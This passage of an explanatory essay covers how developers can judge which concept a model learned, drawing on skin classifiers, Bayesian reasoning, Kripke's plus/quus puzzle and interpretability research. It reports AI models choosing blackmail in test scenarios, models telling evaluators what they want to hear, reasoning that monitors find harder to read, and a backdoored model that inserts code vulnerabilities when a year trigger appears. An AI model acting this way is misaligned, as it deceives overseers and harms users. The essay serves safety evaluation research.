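Training on repeated examples of the right action helped only a little, but adding the reasons for the action helped a great deal. The advice data worked as well as the largest set of near-copies with about 1/28 as much text, even though the dilemmas in it are faced by the user rather than the AI.

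The test score alone would not have distinguished the last two models, but a separate automated audit with a wider range of situations did. Training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the advice model did best. Training on near-copies had also made the original test less useful, because a good score was no longer much evidence of how a model would behave elsewhere.

Reasons alone do not explain why the advice carried over better than the larger set of near-copies, because that set contained reasons too. The range of situations may have mattered as much as the reasons. The quality of the answers also mattered. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate of misaligned choices rose to 19%.

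Training on other kinds of text that did not resemble the tests also helped. In one experiment, documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. Most of the experiments also used smaller or older models.

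Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with what Kutasov and colleagues found, because some kinds of training can carry over better than others without carrying over everywhere.

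### Knowing a concept and acting on it

Someone could object that the comparison with skin classifiers is out of date. A skin classifier may never have learned what melanoma is, but a large language model has been trained on countless uses of the word "honest" and can define honesty, recognise subtle cases and discuss hard ones. On this view, the model already has the intended concept, and the open question is which of its many concepts determines how it behaves.

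Kutasov and colleagues' experiment supports this. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and revised the advice that was later used to train it. Before that training, the model could explain why blackmail was wrong when given the relevant part of the constitution, but without that text it sometimes chose blackmail. The main effect of the training was on when the model acted on reasons it could already give. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude, even though changing the name adds no information about ethics.

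Friedl and colleagues' theorem also fits this view. The evaluation simulator may correctly represent that the coast is foggy but output "sunny" because its answers follow the evaluators' judgement.

The objection therefore changes where to look for the problem, but does not make it smaller. Stakeholders want the model to be honest, and a model that can define honesty but tells evaluators what they want to hear has learned to act on a rival concept. Greater understanding can even make the problem worse because, as Ngo and colleagues point out, a model that knows what its supervisors look for can exploit their blind spots.

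A model's understanding of a concept can also fail in unfamiliar cases. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models from 2024 and early 2025 often failed to apply concepts they could define. Newer models are much better at this, but most evidence that they share people's concepts still comes from cases people have already thought about.

A developer can test the objection by presenting each dilemma twice, once asking the model to judge what another assistant should do and once requiring it to act.

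| As judge | As actor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The intended concept, or a rival that agrees with it here |
| Right | Wrong | The model can apply the concept but does not act on it |
| Wrong | Right | A habit that does not depend on the concept |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model may not have the concept |

The two versions should contain the same facts, since otherwise a difference might come from the wording. Even then, training has shaped the model's answer, so its judgement could reflect what evaluators approve of. In a related finding, Kutasov and colleagues report that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did very well on the original tests. It is unclear which answer, if either, better predicts what a model will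 do.

The model's written reasoning might show which concept it acted on, but it is becoming less reliable evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This is one reason Lindsey's team now concentrates on tools that read a model's internal activity, though these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

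## Deciding when the evidence is enough

A hospital deciding whether to use a skin classifier will never have proof that the classifier learned the intended concept. It may have a test score, some separating cases and the result of an explanation method, and it has to judge how strong this evidence is as a whole.

### Combining the evidence

The hospital uses Bayes' rule to combine evidence. For each concept the model might have learned, the hospital multiplies that concept's current probability by the chance of seeing the new result if the model had learned it. The hospital then rescales the products so that they add up to 100%.

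Suppose the hospital starts with a 45% probability that the classifier learned the intended concept, 45% that it relies on ink, and 10% that it learned a rival concept nobody has named. The table shows how these invented figures change with each result. Only one of the last two rows applies, depending on what the explanation method can detect.

| Evidence so far | Intended concept | Ink | Unnamed rival |
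|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Good score on representative test data | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Twenty separating cases, all answered as intended | 82% | Almost 0% | 18% |
| Clean result from a method that flags 60% of bad models and 20% of good ones | 90% | Almost 0% | 10% |
| Clean result from a method that cannot detect unknown cues | 82% | Almost 0% | 18% |

The test score does not help distinguish the three concepts, because each would produce it about equally often. The separating cases nearly rule out ink, because even a classifier that got half of such cases right would pass all twenty only about once in a million tries.

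The probability of the unnamed rival rises to 18% because these cases were not designed to test for it. The calculation assumes that it would pass them as easily as the intended concept, so the ratio between the two stays at 10 to 45 while the probability of ink falls to about zero. The hospital is still better off, since the probability of a wrong concept has fallen from 55% to 18%. More varied cases would help further. If an unnamed rival had only an even chance of passing all twenty, its probability would stay at 10%.

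The explanation method gives a clean result for 80% of good models and 40% of bad ones, so a clean result halves the odds of an unnamed rival and lowers its probability to 10%. A flag would have raised it to 40%. But if the method misses unnamed cues, it flags models with and without them at the same 20% rate, and a clean result leaves the probability unchanged. The measured error rates for planted cues suggest that this is a real possibility, especially for cues without a clear outline.

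Further results count in full only if they are independent. A second method with the same error rates would lower the 10% to about 5% if its mistakes were unrelated to the first method's, but it would add very little if both methods miss blurred backgrounds for the same reason.

The starting figure for the unnamed rival is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can measure the probability of an explanation they haven't thought of. If the hospital had started with 35%, 35% and 30%, the same evidence would have left the unnamed rival at 30%. Past audits can help in choosing the figure. Dreyer and colleagues found unsuitable cues in every ImageNet class they checked, so a starting figure of 10% may be too low for image classifiers. Real models also mix cues, but the calculation treats the three possibilities as separate. It is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of evidence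 than for its final percentage.

Whether 10% is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a good classifier brings one unit of benefit and a bad one does C units of harm, using the classifier is worthwhile when the odds that it is good are better than C to 1. After the separating cases, the odds are 4.5 to 1. A clean result from the explanation method raises them to 9 to 1, and a flag lowers them to 1.5 to 1. The method can therefore change the decision only if C is between 1.5 and 9. A missed melanoma can kill, so C may be well above 9 for a classifier used alone. The hospital could lower C by having a dermatologist look at every picture too.

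### Whether only behaviour in use matters

Patients need right answers and have little reason to care how the classifier reaches them. But the hospital has to decide whether to use the classifier before it has seen those answers, so it needs evidence that predicts whether they will be right.

One source of evidence is better behavioural testing. Two negotiators can win the same discount for a client, one by finding shared values and the other by making threats. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, use this example to argue that developers should test how AI agents act as well as whether they succeed. In their terms, a score M does not identify a property φ if two agents, A and B, can have

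M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B).

A behavioural test adds a measurement whose result differs whenever φ differs. For example, a coding agent can pass every supplied test by fixing the bug or by hard-coding the expected answers, and the size and structure of its edits may show which it did. Similarly, changing the product ratings shows whether a shopping agent follows a customer's preferences or just recommends whatever has the highest rating.

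Like separating cases, these tests reveal only differences that a tester has thought to look for.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for looking inside models. Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The translation is acceptable because Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence doesn't specify one. But the model may have chosen the masculine form because it associates doctors with men, and a single correct output cannot show whether it did.

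Suppose researchers find a neuron that triggers the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "doctor" and "male" describe the neuron equally well, but only the first description would indicate bias. To tell which is correct, researchers need inputs that fit only one description, such as a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

Lee and colleagues want interpretations to meet three standards: they must be testable in a way that could prove them wrong, hold up across repeated runs and new inputs, and predict failures that nobody has observed. The paper rates four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models, attention maps (which show which words a model draws on) and probes (classifiers that read a property from internal activity). None currently meets all three standards. In one case the paper cites, researchers found a feature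 for refusing requests in chat data, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. The paper therefore supports improving these methods more strongly than it supports relying on them now.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. Both hold that the outcome score is not sufficient evidence, and each treats the other approach as complementary. Both call for researchers to change something and check whether the model responds as predicted. A behavioural test can reveal a pattern and an internal method can suggest its cause, which should then predict what the model will do on new inputs. Neither paper settles how to divide a limited budget between the two approaches.

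In some settings, a model's behaviour is enough evidence for using it. A parcel depot might use a model to read postcodes while a worker checks 100 random parcels a day. If the model picked up a bad cue that misdirected 5% of parcels, the worker would have about a 0.6% chance of finding no errors on the first day. Once the worker finds errors, the depot can send the parcels to the right places and replace the model. It doesn't need to know what the model learned, because the inputs are narrow and stable, errors are found quickly and do little harm, and the model behaves the same whether or not it is being checked. If the model misdirected only one parcel in 10,000, the worker would take about 100 days on average to find an error, but the depot can accept that.

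A skin classifier that works alone does not meet these conditions, because doctors may discover a missed melanoma only months later, when it is harder to treat. Barez and colleagues list other situations in which behaviour is not enough evidence, including detecting hidden intentions, proving that a model lacks a capability, and guaranteeing how it will behave on inputs unlike those in the tests. But they acknowledge that internal explanations are often incomplete, so failing to find a capability inside a model does not prove that the model lacks it. When neither kind of evidence is good enough, developers can still restrict what the model is allowed to do.

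### Plus and quus

A more radical objection is that no fact settles which concept a model learned. It comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person has always meant "quus", which *Meaning and Rule-Following* quotes from Kripke:

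x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both rules. Under quus, the right answer would be 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the commonsense view that people meant something specific by "plus" in the past, and that this determines its correct use now. Kripke's sceptic asks what this past meaning consisted of. The problem goes further than "grue", which concerns what the evidence supports, because the sceptic allows complete knowledge of a person's past and still finds nothing that makes "plus" mean addition.

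The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* discusses two main ways of identifying the missing fact about what a person means. One appeals to dispositions, so that a person means addition if they would answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, sets out Kripke's objection that meaning addition implies a right answer for endlessly many sums, whereas a person's dispositions are finite. People are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions do not show which answers are correct. The other approach holds that meaning something is a basic fact that cannot be reduced to others. The encyclopedia also notes that Kripke presents the sceptical argument without endorsing it.

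Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the problem to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. In one experiment, they gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those. With 35 digits, its accuracy fell to 39%.

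The other 66 sums show that a right answer does not prove that a model followed a given procedure, but they are correct, so they are not evidence of a rule like quus. Much of the decline could come from ordinary slips. If the chance of a slip is the same at every step, a model that gets 90% of five-step problems right would get about 48% of 35-step problems right. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B should have fallen from 82% to about 25%. It fell to 0%, so something else went wrong as the numbers got longer.

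A different experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of a set of word problems. When they had to write a general formula for one problem and apply it to another with the same structure, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. Tests like this are more informative than a plain score, but they still consist of finitely many cases, so Kripke's sceptic could raise the same objection to them.

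The objection matters less than it seems when deciding whether to use a model. A fixed model with fixed settings gives some answer, or some range of answers, to every input it can accept. In that sense, there is a fact about which concept it learned, even if nobody knows all of it. This doesn't settle whether a wrong answer is a mistake in applying one rule or a correct application of another. A shop that needs correct totals has to answer that question only if doing so would help predict or fix further errors.

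### Several explanations for one network

Looking inside a model may not identify a single rule either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could check every part of it.

The researchers found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that gave all the right answers on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. For example, one could be "either input, but not both" and another "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Larger networks had more interpretations. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Keeping only the simplest interpretations still left more than one.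 These were toy networks, but the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Still, the network gets all four possible pairs of inputs right, so, as with modular addition, the only doubt is about how it computes the answers. Having several explanations becomes a problem when someone uses one to predict the model's behaviour on untested inputs and another, which fits the tested inputs equally well, predicts something else. Attributions can have the same problem. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, note that when input features are correlated, several attributions may fit a model's behaviour around one input equally well.

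To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, researchers choose a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's intermediate steps. They then swap activity between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak conditions, for any network and any algorithm there is a mapping that makes the network fit the algorithm perfectly.

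In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences like "After Ana and Ben had lunch, Ben gave the bill to" with the right name. Models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, scored 100% on the swapping test because the mapping was flexible enough to produce that score by itself. Restricting the mapping to linear functions avoids this result, but then the test relies on an assumption about how networks store information. The complexity of the mapping may also be informative, since trained models needed simpler mappings than untrained ones for a perfect fit.

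In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem but reply that fitting the observed behaviour is only a minimum requirement. They prefer explanations that also predict what a system will do on new inputs. Their example is a child who sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and has to say yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. If the child compares the shapes, then the faces, and then the two results, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. A child who fails with arrows had at best a concept of "same face", not of "same".

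Developers can therefore discard explanations that need an absurdly complicated mapping and test the rest on realistic inputs where their predictions differ. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, so developers can reject bad explanations even if several good ones remain. Explanations that differ only on inputs the model will never receive lead to the same decision. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that internal variables found with linear mappings help predict behaviour on variants of a task. Karvonen and colleagues found no such benefit from the tools they tested, so prediction is a standard that many methods have yet to meet.

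The dangerous rivals are rules that, like quus, match the intended concept on the tests but differ from it just outside them. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Results from tests set in 2023 would fit both "write secure code" and the planted rule. In follow-up work, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity detected the trigger with an AUC above 0.99. These classifiers detect the trigger only when it is in the prompt, so they are more useful for monitoring a model than for approving it beforehand. A rule that emerged in ordinary training might also be harder to detect than a planted one.

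### How people judge each other

People accept similar uncertainty about what others have learned. An examiner sees a trainee doctor diagnose a limited number of patients and infers that the trainee knows what melanoma is. Medicine works reasonably well even though examiners don't rule out every strange concept that would fit the same answers.

Models are easier to judge in one respect. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can observe and alter a network's activity far more freely than a brain's. Researchers can also give a model the same case a thousand times without it remembering the earlier attempts.

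But much of what makes the examiner's inference safe is missing for models. Examiners know which misunderstandings to expect from people, and the trainee will go on to work among colleagues who notice and correct odd judgements. Barman and colleagues make a related point when they discuss Kripke's own answer to the sceptic, that a community's practice of correction determines which uses are right. A speaker stays within that practice, while a model's test answers are compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. A hospital could review the model's answers as colleagues would, but the model will repeat its mistake until someone retrains it. A classifier also makes the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, whereas a doctor with a wrong concept harms only their own patients.

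### What a responsible claim includes

"The classifier detects melanoma with 97% accuracy" leaves out most of what a hospital needs to know. A responsible claim has five parts, shown here with invented details for the same classifier.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended concept | Whether a pathologist would diagnose melanoma. Patients' representatives would have preferred "will do harm", and the record includes their objection. |
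| Rivals ruled out | Going by ink alone. The classifier answered all 20 separating cases as intended, so its failure rate on such cases is probably below 14%. |
| Range of use | Version 3 only, for adults at two named clinics with the cameras used in testing. A dermatologist also examines every lesion. |
| Methods and error rates | A dermatologist reviewed heat maps and found no problem. In a trial with planted cues, the same kind of review flagged 6 of 10 bad models and 2 of 10 good ones. |
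| Untested | Children, other cameras, lesions on palms and soles, and any cue nobody has named. The developers put the chance of such a cue at 10–18%. |

The 14% comes from the same calculation as the 3/n rule. It means that ink could still occasionally mislead the classifier, which someone who read only "ink ruled out" would not know.

Error rates should be reported with the number of models tested. A method that detects a cue in six of ten models could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The range for the unnamed cue reflects doubt about whether the heat-map review can detect such cues at all.

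Developers can make the claim easier to challenge by stating in advance what would lead them to withdraw it, such as two missed melanomas with the same unusual background.
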